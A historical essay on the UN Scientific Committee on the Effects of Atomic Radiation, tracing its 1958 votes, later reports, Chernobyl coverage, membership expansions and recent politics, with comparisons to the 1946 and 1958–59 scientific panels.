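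But the committee did not apply the limit evenly. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964) reprints the conclusion of the chapter on genetics, in which the scientists wrote that exposures to radiation "should be reduced wherever possible" and that people should carefully weigh the benefits and hazards of medical and industrial procedures. Every delegation accepted this advice about conduct. It was arguably too general to commit any government to anything, but the delegates evidently did not think that their terms of reference ruled out the word "should".

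The Indian draft is a more serious problem for Sievert's account, because it was a statement of fact. Radiation levels were the first subject the Assembly had assigned to the committee, and the source of a rise in contamination falls within that subject. The report also supported the statement. In an earlier passage, the committee named radioactive waste and accidents as the other possible sources of environmental contamination and called the doses from both "negligible" at the time, which left nuclear explosions as the only large source.

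If Sievert was right that the terms of reference decided the votes, delegates who opposed the Soviet draft because it made a recommendation should have accepted the Indian draft, which stated a fact. Of the ten states that voted against the Soviet draft, four voted for the Indian one: Brazil, France, Japan and the United States. Canada abstained, and the other five opposed both. Sweden, which Sievert represented, was one of the five, so his explanation does not fit his own delegation's votes. He also had some reason to prefer an account in which nobody had refused to state a fact.

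Delegates could reasonably object to the Indian sentence. The phrase "rising contamination" excluded X-rays, because contamination means radioactive material in the environment, and natural radiation, because it was not rising. A hurried reader could have mistaken "the main source of rising contamination" for "the main source of radiation", which would have been badly wrong. According to the report, fallout from all the tests up to then would give the reproductive organs about 10 millirem over 30 years, whereas natural sources give roughly 3,000. Some delegates may also have thought the adopted paragraph was clear enough, or that a sentence ranking bombs first would sound like an argument for a ban.

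These objections concern emphasis and the likely public reaction. Sievert was probably right that the delegates agreed on the science, since there is no sign that anyone disputed the tests' contribution. But the terms of reference do not explain why five delegations voted against stating it.

The discussions were not always as strictly scientific as Sievert claimed. On 13 June, the last day of the session, A. Halawani of the United Arab Republic warned that if France tested nuclear weapons in the Sahara, sandstorms would put African countries in grave danger. The spread of radioactive dust is a scientific subject, but Halawani was also criticizing the possible plans of another member of the committee. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

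### The debate of December 1958

Delegates had already used the report in the argument over nuclear tests before the First Committee discussed it at four meetings from 5 to 8 December. On 4 November the rapporteur on disarmament told the UN General Assembly that speakers had cited the report as one reason to deal with tests urgently. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun negotiating a test ban in Geneva a few days earlier.

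Lall, speaking for India, did not mention his country's defeated draft. He said that the scientists had repeatedly emphasized the "imperative need to reduce radiation levels throughout the world", which is stronger than paragraph 54 but has some support in the chapter on genetics. He regretted that the committee, through no fault of its own, had lacked information from a large part of the world, presumably meaning China. He wanted the scientists to continue collecting data at least as long as the tests went on.

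Barco presented the report largely as an American achievement and a practical guide. He said the United States had helped set up 94 monitoring stations in 14 countries and had analysed some 25,000 samples, and that about a fifth of the papers the committee received were American. He expected the report to help doctors, engineers and safety officials. He also said governments now had a better basis for their own evaluations, which agrees with the last sentence of paragraph 54. The minutes of his speech contain no reference to weapons tests.

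Zorin gave his casualty figure and told the First Committee that the scientists had found it imperative to halt contamination by test explosions. In fact, the scientists had written only that halting it would benefit health, and had left the decision to governments. He then complained that the Soviet draft in the footnote had made the point "more forthrightly". Because the dissent was printed, he could claim the committee's authority for the Soviet position and criticize the majority for timidity in the same speech.

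His claim about the extra strontium in a rice diet was better supported. The committee estimated that past tests would give the bone marrow an average lifetime dose of 960 millirem on such a diet and 160 on a milk diet. His claim that wind patterns protected the United States from direct fallout from its Pacific tests is less consistent with the measurements. In mid-1957 there were about 8 millicuries of strontium-90 per square kilometre in Japan, and between 4 and 21 in the United States. The American figures show that fallout did reach the country, but they include fallout from tests in Nevada, so they do not settle whether the winds kept Pacific fallout away.

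The three delegates agreed on the committee's future. All of its fifteen members except the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Brazil sponsored a resolution asking it to continue its work. Zorin nevertheless promised Soviet support, and the First Committee adopted the text unanimously on 8 December. It called for the UN General Assembly to note with satisfaction "the unanimously adopted report" and to urge everyone concerned to take note of the views expressed in the report. The resolution did not mention weapons tests or the votes on paragraph 54.

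## Keeping agreement through later crises and a larger membership

For almost three years after the Assembly asked the scientists to continue, they worked in unusual calm because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and that October exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, still the largest ever. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviet Union and atmospheric testing the following April. The committee had to finish its second full report while this testing was under way, which made 1962 a harder test of the delegates' ability to agree than 1958.

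### The 1962 report

During the quiet years, the members had built habits of co-operation across the blocs. The UN General Assembly's *839th plenary meeting* (1959) records a debate on a resolution sponsored by eleven governments, including Canada, Italy and Norway from the Western bloc and Czechoslovakia from the Eastern bloc. Canada's representative, Green, said the text came from long negotiations between delegations of different political opinions and did not try to direct the scientific work. He offered to analyse samples of air, water, soil and food from 20 to 25 foreign stations in each category, and Japan made a similar offer. Czechoslovakia invited the committee to hold a session in Prague and promised to pay the extra cost.

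Czechoslovakia still used its speech to argue against testing. Its representative, Nosek, said that bomb debris left the stratosphere faster than scientists had thought, with a half-life of one to three years instead of six to ten. He concluded that people then alive would receive five times the dose scientists had expected.

For strontium-90, the increase in fallout is much smaller than Nosek's factor of five. If half the debris comes down every *t* years and half the strontium decays every 29 years, the share that reaches the ground is 29 ÷ (29 + *t*). This gives 78 percent when *t* is eight years and 94 percent when it is two, an increase of about a fifth. Faster fallout also brings down short-lived isotopes that would otherwise have decayed in the air, and these would have to account for much of his figure. He had better reason to welcome the committee's decision to study carbon-14 at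 its eighth session, since the secretariat had left it out of its 1958 table of injuries.

In its 1962 report, the committee wrote that there was no effective way to prevent the harm from worldwide contamination by nuclear explosions. It concluded that a "final cessation of nuclear tests" would benefit present and future generations. This was stronger than the 1958 paragraph, in which the delegates had spoken only of ending contamination from explosions. The new sentence refers to the tests themselves, as the defeated Soviet draft had, but it still describes a benefit to health and makes no demand on governments.

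The delegates could probably accept the sentence because by 1962 the American, British and Soviet governments all said they wanted a permanent test ban and were arguing about inspection. The word "final" suited the Americans and British, who did not want another informal pause that the Soviet Union could suddenly end. The sentence also reflected badly on both sides, since both were testing again.

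It is unclear who proposed the wording, or whether the delegates voted on rival versions as they had in 1958. The report is therefore good evidence that they could agree during a crisis, but it reveals little about how they did so. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2010) also attributes to Australia the claim that the first two reports laid the scientific grounds for the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The 1962 report complicates that claim, because the treaty negotiated in 1963 still allowed underground tests and so did not go as far as the report's wording.

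### From votes to consensus

The committee now adopts its texts by consensus, so a text passes if no member formally objects. In 2010 its chairman, Norman Gentner of Canada, described this practice to the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which by then handled the subject. The practice has no obvious starting date. Other United Nations bodies were moving toward consensus in the 1960s. The committee on outer space announced in March 1962 that it would try to work without votes, and the Assembly avoided voting in its 1964 session because of a dispute over Soviet and French debts.

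UNSCEAR had its own reasons to avoid votes. The test ban treaty had removed most of the cause for another dispute like the one over paragraph 54. Votes were also of little use on the remaining subjects. Knowing that a risk estimate had passed by ten votes to five would not help a health ministry set a dose limit, and a delegation in the minority could have told its government to ignore the estimate.

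The way the committee prepared its drafts also helped. UNSCEAR (1994) describes a procedure in which the secretariat wrote working papers with a small group of consultants appointed by the Secretary-General, and the delegations developed them over several annual sessions. In 1958, by contrast, the Soviet delegation had drafted whole chapters. When the secretariat writes the drafts, a delegate can ask for changes without attacking another government's text.

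Consensus has drawbacks. A consensus text hides which governments wanted stronger or weaker wording, information that the 1958 footnotes gave readers. Requiring consensus also gives each member more power over the wording than a vote would, and the easiest way to satisfy a reluctant member is to postpone the subject.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. UNSCEAR covered the accident in its 1988 report, and a Soviet delegation took part. This tested the committee's agreement in a new way, because the contamination came from a single member rather than from both blocs, as it had in 1958.

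The delegates again reached agreement, and Soviet doctors supplied an appendix on the plant workers and firemen who had fallen ill from very large doses. The committee put the total dose to the world's population at about 600,000 person-sieverts. A sievert is 100 rem, and a person-sievert is one sievert received by one person or spread over many. For low doses, the risk estimates of the time imply about a 5 percent chance of a fatal cancer per sievert, if risk is proportional to dose. The multiplication is simple:

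600,000 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 30,000 deaths

These deaths would be spread over many decades and most of the northern hemisphere. Whether the figure means anything depends on the old question of whether there is a threshold dose below which radiation does no harm. In its 2008 report, the committee declined to project deaths among people who received low doses from Chernobyl because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. This was a retreat from 1958, when the drafters printed estimates with and without a threshold. Gentner told the Fourth Committee in 2010 that experts and the public still disagreed widely about the number of deaths. He said the main issue was whether to treat a tiny dose to many people in the same way as a large dose to a few.

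A more serious weakness of the 1988 report was its dependence on Soviet data. Scientists in Sweden or Austria could measure the fallout in their own countries, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could check conditions in the villages near the reactor. In the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (1990), Buravkin, who spoke for the Byelorussian Soviet republic, said that secrecy and Moscow's monopoly on atomic matters had made it harder for his government to give the committee information on the accident. He said that the official estimates of people's health had proved inaccurate, and that the disaster had affected a third of the republic's territory and a fifth of its people. Ukraine's representative added that the authorities had at first neglected some basic problems, so data were missing for the areas close to the plant.

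Byelorussia and Ukraine had their own seats in the Assembly but not on the scientific committee, where the Soviet delegation represented them. Both now rejected the lifetime dose limits that experts had proposed for people in contaminated areas. Leonid Ilyin, who directed the Moscow institute that Lebedinsky had once run, was the best-known defender of a limit of 350 millisieverts. Protection limits were outside UNSCEAR's mandate, but the dispute shows how far removed a single national delegation could be from the people whose exposure it reported.

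The committee was slow to deal with thyroid cancer, the clearest long-term effect of the Chernobyl accident. Doctors in Belarus reported a sharp rise among children in 1992. In June 1994 the committee wrote that it was aware of such reports and intended to examine them later. Its 2000 report examined them and described about 1,800 cases in people exposed as children. The delay may not have been political, since many Western specialists had also doubted the first reports. Gentner writes that the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three most affected states, later judged the 2000 report accurate.

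The end of the Soviet Union improved the evidence. The 1994 report includes a study of 28,000 people exposed to radioactive waste released into the river Techa between 1948 and 1951, which found some sign of extra leukaemia. The waste came from the plant that made plutonium for the first Soviet bombs. Soviet delegates had sat on the committee for more than thirty years while this exposure was secret, and the agreement of 1958 did not lead to its disclosure.

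### From 15 states to 31

The Assembly has enlarged the committee four times. UNSCEAR lists the additions, and the last column of the table compares the committee's size with United Nations membership in each year.

| Year | States added | Total | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Original members | 15 | 25% |
| 1973 | West Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan | 20 | 15% |
| 1986 | China | 21 | 13% |
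| 2011 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 | 14% |
| 2021 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 | 16% |

The five countries added in 1973 roughly kept the committee's balance. West Germany was an American ally and Poland a Soviet one, and the other three gave Asia, Latin America and Africa one more seat each. The People's Republic of China had held China's place in the United Nations for two years, but it got no seat on the committee. It was still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and had refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

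China's last atmospheric test was in 1980, and in March 1986 its government announced that it would conduct no more. The Assembly invited China to join the committee on 3 December of that year, 31 years to the day after creating it. The timing suggests that the announcement made the invitation easier, though the Chernobyl accident that April had also made radiation a pressing subject. China was included only after its fallout was no longer in active dispute. In 1994 the committee noted that the largest study comparing areas of high and low natural radiation was Chinese. The study had found no significant difference in cancer between the areas.

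The next enlargement took much longer. The United Nations' *Broad Support Emerges for Reinforcing Scientific Committee's Budget* (2006) reports that Belarus and Pakistan were asking for seats by 2006, when the committee's secretariat had one professional on its staff. By 2010, six states were attending as observers. The 20 members present at that year's session told the Assembly that 21 was about the right size. The United Nations' *Amid 'Renaissance of Nuclear Energy', Users Eager to Evaluate Risk* (2010) summarizes them as saying that their efficiency depended largely on "consensual decision-making among scientists" and that a large increase in membership might damage it.

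Dixon and Wadsworth had made the same argument about unwieldiness in 1955, and the practice of consensus had strengthened it. But the existing members were poor judges of how much the committee needed them. Belarus pointed out that one of them had contributed nothing for ten years. Gentner said that the committee had written to five countries that had missed recent sessions, and only one had replied.

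The members suggested bringing in outside specialists without giving the specialists' states seats, for example by including them in mixed delegations. UNSCEAR cites Dutch scientists who joined Belgium's delegation, as J. A. Cohen had done half a century earlier, and Czech scientists who joined Slovakia's. India said it would never share its seat with a neighbour.

India's case shows why competence is hard to use as a test for membership. The committee had asked India to justify its membership because the country had not answered surveys on radiation exposure in time for three reports. India's representative in the Fourth Committee replied that the survey forms were unacceptable, that figures on releases from reactors could frighten the public, and that a sovereign state might withhold information for national security. Nobody doubted that India had good radiation scientists, but their government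 did not want to release the numbers, and if a rule had punished this, the committee would have lost the scientists too. Indonesia warned that people might see the committee as politicized if it decided "who should be in" and who should be out.

In 2011 the Assembly admitted all six observers, and it later adopted a written procedure for adding members. A state may express interest at any time, but the Secretary-General sends the Assembly a list of candidates only once every ten years, with the next list due in 2027. Each candidate sends a scientist as an observer, the committee advises on whether the state has taken a fair part in the work, and the Assembly decides on membership in the fourth year.

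The United States tried to amend this text in November 2018, when Iran was one of four candidates. The UN General Assembly recorded 7 votes for the amendment, 17 against and 114 abstentions. The Fourth Committee then kept the paragraph on admission by 136 votes to 2, with only the United States and Israel opposed. Hostility to Iran's candidacy probably explains those two votes. Iran had a good answer to this opposition. The *Statement on Joint General Debate, 4th Committee* from Iran's Mission to the UN noted the scientific committee's advice that all four candidates compared favourably with the criteria.

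After losing both votes, the United States let the whole resolution pass without a vote, much as the Soviet delegation had done with the 1958 report. The UN General Assembly admitted Iran and the other three countries to UNSCEAR in December 2021, again without a vote. The governments had argued over membership in New York and kept the dispute out of the scientists' meetings.

### How delegates and texts are chosen now

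The committee can advise the Assembly on which states to admit, but each government still picks its own delegation. For example, *Results of the 72nd Session* (Akleyev, Azizova and colleagues, 2025), the delegates' own account, lists scientists from state institutes in the Russian delegation of June 2025, two of them from the centre that absorbed Lebedinsky's. A photograph of the delegation also shows a diplomat from Russia's mission in Vienna.

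The drafting has changed more, because groups of experts now write the scientific annexes, the long technical studies behind the committee's conclusions. The group on second cancers after radiotherapy had 37 experts from 17 member states, four of them critical reviewers, plus observers from three international organizations. The committee also recruits scientists from states without a seat, recently from Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Delegations receive the draft about two months before the session and send written comments. At the session they discuss the disputed points and approve the annex, subject to agreed changes.

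The Russian account gives figures for the three drafts of 2025:

| Draft | Written comments | Countries commenting | Comments left for discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation and cancer | 1,008 | 18 | 43 |
| Heart and circulation | 1,041 | 15 | 23 |
| Nervous system (progress report) | 79 | 11 | 11 |

The experts had settled more than 95 percent of the comments on the two finished studies before the Vienna meeting, which left little to vote on. The remaining points could still be substantial. The delegates approved the study of heart disease only after a long discussion and a check of the original data. But nearly half the members sent no comments on the cancer draft, so in practice a consensus of 31 states reflects the work of perhaps 20.

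The third draft is about the nervous system. In 1956, Warren complained that the Soviet scientists preferred this subject to genetics, but an American, Kerry O'Banion, now leads the study of it.

The committee still notes that radiation protection is outside its mandate, but its members sometimes give advice, as the delegates did in 1958. In 2024 they wrote that fear of a second cancer should not by itself dissuade patients from radiotherapy. That year they also raised their estimate of the average natural dose from 2.4 to 3.0 millisieverts a year, mainly because they had better data on radon from more countries. In the 1950s an increase of this size would have helped the states testing nuclear weapons, because it would have made the doses from fallout look smaller in comparison.

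### Since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both had seats on the committee when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. The committee met in Vienna less than three months later, and Russian scientists attended and published their usual account of the session. Overall attendance remained high after the invasion. In 2019, 25 of the 27 members had taken part (UN Information Service, 2019). *United Nations Scientific Committee Concludes 70th Session* (UN Information Service, 2023) reports that 30 of 31 took part in June 2023.

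In June 2025, 120 experts from 29 member states attended the UNSCEAR session, including Russians, Ukrainians, Americans and Chinese. Iran and Sudan were absent. Sudan was in a civil war, and Israel had begun bombing Iran three days before the session opened. Akleyev and colleagues describe the mood as creative and friendly. This is weak evidence of how the Ukrainians felt, because Russian delegates had an interest in presenting themselves as welcome colleagues, but the approval of both studies is on record.

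Russia has been less relaxed in New York. At the Fourth Committee's debate in October 2024, the Russian delegate objected to "political value judgements" in UNSCEAR's report and to any study of the radiological effects of nuclear conflict, according to the United Nations' *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation*. Ukraine praised UNSCEAR's attention to the possible impact of military action on nuclear safety. The resolution still passed without a vote.

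Governments sent the most divisive subject, the effects of nuclear war, to a separate panel of scientists proposed by Ireland and New Zealand. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Committee Advances Study of Nuclear War Effects Without US Support* (2024) reports that the proposal won 144 votes in committee on 1 November 2024, with Russia, Britain and France against and the United States abstaining. This spared UNSCEAR a dispute that might have broken its consensus, but it also means that a不 new panel, rather than the established body on radiation, is examining the largest doses that people might ever receive.

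The Assembly has more trouble agreeing when it debates Chernobyl itself. In December 2025 it adopted a Ukrainian resolution on the consequences of the disaster by 97 votes to 8, with 39 abstentions. Online.UA's *The US and Russia voted against Ukraine's resolution at the UN* lists China and Belarus among the other opponents. The Assembly also voted not to consider a rival text from Belarus. Diakonov (2025), in *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Chornobyl*, notes that a Russian drone had damaged the shelter over the ruined reactor that February. Six months before the resolution, scientists from all these countries had jointly approved a study of radiation and cancer.

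The cancer study also tested the American delegation. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, even at the smallest doses. Four weeks later UNSCEAR approved an annex stating that the evidence for some cancers at doses below 0.1 gray (roughly 10 rem) had become stronger. Risk appeared to rise in a straight line with dose for many types of cancer, though not for leukaemia and two others. The American delegation did not block the text. This is only modest evidence that governments still leave their scientists free on technical findings, because it may be that nobody in Washington was following the draft.

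American scientists also kept leading roles. Besides O'Banion, Lawrence Dauer co-led the group on heart disease with a German colleague. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but UNSCEAR was not on the list.

Funding shortages have harmed the committee more than any dispute between its members. Jaworowski (2003) wrote in *UNSCEAR Back on the Job* that cuts by the United Nations Environment Programme, which provides the committee's secretariat, left it unable to meet for about two years until January 2003. He was a Polish radiation scientist who strongly opposed the straight-line assumption, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of the cuts. In 2024 the committee received only 60 percent of its non-staff budget, and 16 governments paid for their own delegates'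 travel. Argentina objected that voluntary contributions could affect the committee's independence.

In 2025 the chair, Sarah Baatout of Belgium, told the delegates that several countries had cut or delayed their payments to the United Nations, whose budget had shrunk by about 20 percent. The United States, which owes the largest share of that budget, was far behind with its dues. The committee postponed a study of radiation and the eye until 2026. If an American government wanted to weaken the committee, paying late would have much the same effect as withdrawing its scientists or objecting to the text of a report, but without any recorded dissent.

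## Testing what made the agreement possible

The agreement in UNSCEAR could have had several causes, and a government that wanted to copy the committee would need to know which ones mattered. Scientists from both blocs may have learned the same science and so read the evidence the same way. They may have agreed easily because their report made no demands on governments, or because the ranges it estimated were too wide to dispute. Critics suspect that every government simply wanted to calm the public, or that most of the evidence came from one side. These explanations may all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

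| Explanation | What one would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Shared scientific training | Scientists agree on evidence even when their governments want different answers, and their disagreements cut across the blocs |
| A mandate without recommendations | Delegates agree on findings and split when a text touches policy |
| Wide estimates | Agreement holds where a text can give a range and fails where it must give one figure |
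| A common wish to calm the public | The report is reassuring, and all the testing states welcome it for that reason |
| Evidence mainly from one side | The report repeats that side's conclusions, and the others object once they have data of their own |

All five conditions were present to some extent in June 1958, so UNSCEAR's record is not enough to fully separate their effects. But American and Soviet scientists also worked together on the control of atomic energy in 1946 and on the detection of nuclear tests in 1958 and 1959. Those efforts are useful comparisons because their success was less lasting.

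### The critics' case

Historians of science have made two main criticisms of the idea that UNSCEAR's agreement was purely scientific. The first is that political leaders used expert committees on radiation to restore public trust. A few specialists moved between these committees, so the apparent consensus among them was partly a result of their shared membership. On this view, a long inquiry also helped governments put off more radical measures, above all a test ban.

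The other criticism concerns intelligence. The United States had been tracking foreign nuclear explosions since the late 1940s. A United Nations programme that got more countries to sample their air and rain could provide it with data on Soviet bombs as well as on health. These historians argue that intelligence ambitions shaped the committee, as did some governments' wish to limit what an international project would find out about fallout.

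The small circle certainly existed. Warren, the American representative, had also chaired the American Academy's committee on the pathologic effects of radiation, as the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission noted in its analysis of the Academy's 1956 report. Mayneord served on both the committee behind the British national report and the British delegation at the United Nations. John Cockcroft, a physicist on the same British committee, went to Geneva in 1958 as an expert on detecting nuclear tests. But because this circle was mostly Western, it does little to explain why Lebedinsky agreed with Warren and Mayneord, though it helps explain why those two agreed with each other.

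The argument about delay is hard to confirm. In 1955 the First Committee rejected even an amendment on experimental explosions by more than two to one, so the testing states hardly needed a scientific inquiry to protect them from the Assembly. Intelligence gathering would explain why the United States paid for sampling stations abroad, but not why the Soviet Union accepted a report that drew on data from those stations. If anything, it gave the Soviet government a reason to object.

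The critics have a stronger case about the committee's design. In 1958 the Secretary-General suggested widening its work, with ideas that included an international monitoring service and laboratory. According to the UN General Assembly's minutes of 5 December, Zorin said that such projects would only distract the committee and duplicate the work of others. Giscard d'Estaing, for France, opposed new activities that other agencies could handle and wanted the budget kept the same. France carried out its first nuclear test fourteen months later. Warren had taken a similar position in June, but Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, asked the Assembly to strengthen the committee's work.

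Governments on both sides that tested bombs, or were about to, therefore preferred a committee without instruments of its own. Hiding tests may not have been their only motive, since South Africa, which had none to hide, also complained about duplication. Still, this preference is the best evidence that the great powers shared an interest in keeping UNSCEAR modest.

A shared wish to calm the public is a much less plausible explanation. It fits the American and British governments fairly well, but Zorin used the report to alarm people. In the speech with his casualty figure, he also said that American tests in the Pacific exposed Asians to the most contamination and had given islanders large doses through their rainwater. The Soviet government probably did want calm about its own fallout. Later that morning, Sievert reported that radioactivity in the upper atmosphere over Sweden had recently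 reached five times the previous record, and that the Swedish public was justifiably concerned. He named no country, but the Soviet Union had exploded a series of large bombs in the Arctic that autumn.

### How much of the evidence was American

The people behind the American and British national studies were in private contact from April 1955, the month the Rockefeller Foundation funded the American Academy's study. When Strauss analysed both reports for Stassen in July 1956, he wrote that they were in good agreement considering, among other things, "the independence of the two studies". The contacts make the match between the reports weaker confirmation than Strauss implied, although they do not prove that anyone changed a conclusion to suit the other side.

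Strauss also wrote that neither report contained major data that his agency did not already have. The agency's staff noted in the attached analysis that it had also supplied much of the basic data for the ICRP. UNSCEAR was thus the latest of several bodies to work largely from the same American measurements.

Barco put the American share of the papers UNSCEAR received at about 20 percent, which comes to roughly 40 papers. That is a large share for one country among dozens, but four-fifths of the papers came from others. The share probably understates American influence on the fallout figures, because the United States had also supported monitoring abroad.

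Barco also told the First Committee that UNSCEAR's estimated doses corresponded very closely to those in the Academy's 1956 report. A rough check bears this out for fallout. The Academy's geneticists had estimated that if tests continued at the rate of the previous five years, the average American would receive about 0.1 roentgen to the reproductive organs by age 30, with a possible range from 0.02 to 0.5. UNSCEAR's secretariat calculated that each year of tests would eventually deliver 5.3 millirem. If testing went on long enough for fallout to level off, 30 years would bring:

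30 × 5.3 millirem ≈ 160 millirem, or 0.16 rem

For gamma rays a roentgen and a rem are nearly the same, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.6. They cover different populations and periods, so the comparison is weak evidence, but the secretariat's figure is well within the Academy's range.

The estimates probably matched partly because one group copied the other and partly because both were about right. Soviet laboratories had made their own measurements of strontium in children's bones, so Soviet delegates could check some of the evidence. On genetics, the Academy's geneticists thought the dose that would double human mutations most likely lay between 30 and 80 roentgens, while UNSCEAR's secretariat worked with anything from 10 to 100 rem, so its drafters did not simply adopt the American figure.

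The Academy's and UNSCEAR's reports differed more in their conclusions than in their doses. Strauss's staff called the Academy's report "totally reassuring as regards nuclear weapons testing". The Academy's pathologists, under Warren, had concluded that strontium-90 was not a current threat and that exposure within their proposed limits carried a minimal risk of leukaemia. Two years later UNSCEAR, with Warren again present, published estimates of leukaemia and genetic damage from continued tests and called the hazards new and largely unknown. It also accepted that very small doses could cause genetic harm. American officials recognized the doses in UNSCEAR's report, but Lodge had good reason to worry about how people would read it.

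Barco and Sievert both credited the agreement to scientific harmony. They were asking the Assembly to extend the committee's life, so they were unlikely to dwell on its quarrels, and Warren's private account of the October 1956 session was much less flattering. But their explanation had some merit, because the scientists accepted statements about harm that the largest supplier of evidence would have found more convenient to leave out.

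### The scientists of 1946

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which was separate from the American agency with a similar name, first met in June 1946. The General Assembly had told it to propose ways of sharing basic science, restricting atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons and protecting complying states against those that cheated. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. They soon deadlocked because the United States insisted on international inspection, which the Soviet Union considered a violation of sovereignty.

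As Time reported, the commission then set aside the political debate and turned to technical fact-finding. Governments had sent representatives with advisers, and the scientists on the commission's Scientific and Technical Committee, chaired by the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers, apparently came from these delegations. The United Nations' *Report of the Chairman of the Scientific and Technical Committee* (1946), dated 27 September, explains how uranium and thorium become nuclear fuel, how the fuel can be used, and where somebody might divert it or work in secret. The scientists found no scientific reason to think that effective control was technically impossible, and they did not address whether it was politically possible.

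All twelve delegations accepted this. The evidence was even more one-sided than UNSCEAR's, because only the United States had built atomic bombs. The scientists' report includes an appendix on the cost and size of the American bomb project but none on any other country's. Soviet scientists could have added little without revealing their own secret programme.

The agreement had almost no effect on the negotiations. In December the commission adopted the scientists' conclusions and turned to what a treaty should contain. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet representative refused to take part in discussing the draft. Poland's representative saw no benefit in any report until the great powers had agreed on principles. The working committee could not agree on whether a state that broke the treaty might escape punishment "by veto or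 otherwise". The majority adopted the report, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The negotiations later failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb.

The scientists could agree that control was feasible because no country yet had to admit inspectors. Their governments disagreed as soon as they began discussing who would inspect whom and what would happen to a country that cheated.

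### Geneva in the summer of 1958

On 1 July 1958, less than three weeks after UNSCEAR's delegates adopted their report, another group of scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect violations of a possible agreement to stop nuclear tests. Jacobson and Stein reconstructed the talks in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), using the records and interviews with most of the American scientists who took part. The Soviet government held that a technical agreement would commit everyone to ending tests, but the American government disagreed.

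The United States, Britain, France and Canada chose the experts on one side, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania chose those on the other. This gave the Soviet side the parity it had never had in UNSCEAR. The US government tried to balance its delegation between supporters and opponents of a test ban. Strauss proposed Edward Teller, a strong opponent, but met so much resistance that he suggested Ernest Lawrence instead. James Fisk, a physicist and telephone company executive whom officials regarded as neutral, led the Western panel. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Eastern panel, which also included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was largely deciding the Eastern position.

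The American scientists had very little guidance. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told reporters that he had asked them to treat their task as a "purely scientific technical job". He did not tell them how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate, although the size of any detection system depended on that limit.

They also had very little evidence about underground tests. Seismographs can pick up such explosions, but they have to distinguish them from earthquakes, and everyone was extrapolating from a single American test of 1.7 kilotons in September 1957. For explosions at high altitude the scientists had no data at all, and there they sensibly declined to recommend a system. They had just one more case to go on for underground tests, and yet they considered three systems in some detail:

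| Proposed system | Control posts | What Western scientists expected it to do underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Identify 5 percent of 1-kiloton explosions, 50 percent at 5 kilotons and 90 percent at 20 |
| First American | About 650 | Identify 90 percent of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Western compromise, presented by Britain | About 170, plus ships | Recognize about 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons as natural, but few equivalent to 1 kiloton |

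Fisk suggested a report listing all three systems with their strengths and weaknesses, similar to how UNSCEAR had just handled leukaemia. Fedorov would accept only a report with one system. Fisk tried desperately to learn from Washington whether the compromise was an acceptable risk, but nobody would tell him. The scientists agreed on the compromise anyway on 11 August, and ten days later they announced that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible.

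Neither side had told the other all it knew. Fedorov said that the Soviet Union had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, although the United States had announced only 14. The Americans had planned 32 explosions but only 30 had taken place, so they concluded that the Soviet figure came from something other than the detection methods under discussion, possibly from intercepted radio messages.

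The agreement led quickly to negotiations on a test ban, which opened in Geneva on 31 October. New American underground tests that month indicated that about twice as many earthquakes as expected would resemble an explosion of a given size, and that seismographs were worse at telling the two apart. The smallest explosion that the proposed system could reliably identify rose from about 5 kilotons to about 20. The American delegation presented the new data on 5 January 1959 without proposing how to deal with them. Tsarapkin suspected that the data were an excuse to send more inspectors into the Soviet Union and refused to reopen the experts' conclusions. James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the news "spread a pall over the negotiations".

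UNSCEAR had been through something similar a month earlier. Sievert told the First Committee that new research cast doubt on an assumption about mutations. Going further than the geneticists' results required, he added that if leukaemia also began with mutations in the body's cells, small amounts of caesium and strontium might have a negligible effect over a long time. That would have undercut much of the case against testing, and Zorin had just based a speech on the old assumption. Yet three days later the Soviet delegation joined everyone else in asking UNSCEAR to continue. UNSCEAR had called its estimates tentative, and no government had to do anything different if they changed. In the test ban talks, by contrast, the system of 170 to 180 posts remained the fixed basis for bargaining for three years.

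### The failure of late 1959

The Soviet Union finally agreed in November 1959 to let scientists look at the new data. The formal task was to find objective instrument readings that would determine when an international body could send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The diplomats spent three weeks on the terms of reference and then gave the scientists about two and a half weeks to report.

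Governments again picked the experts, and Fisk and Fedorov again led the two main delegations. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that firm political limits kept them from accepting anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958, made a complete ban look unenforceable, or justified more posts and inspections on Soviet soil. The American scientists had no comparable orders, but they now knew that an agreed text might bind their government for years, so they were as cautious as they could be.

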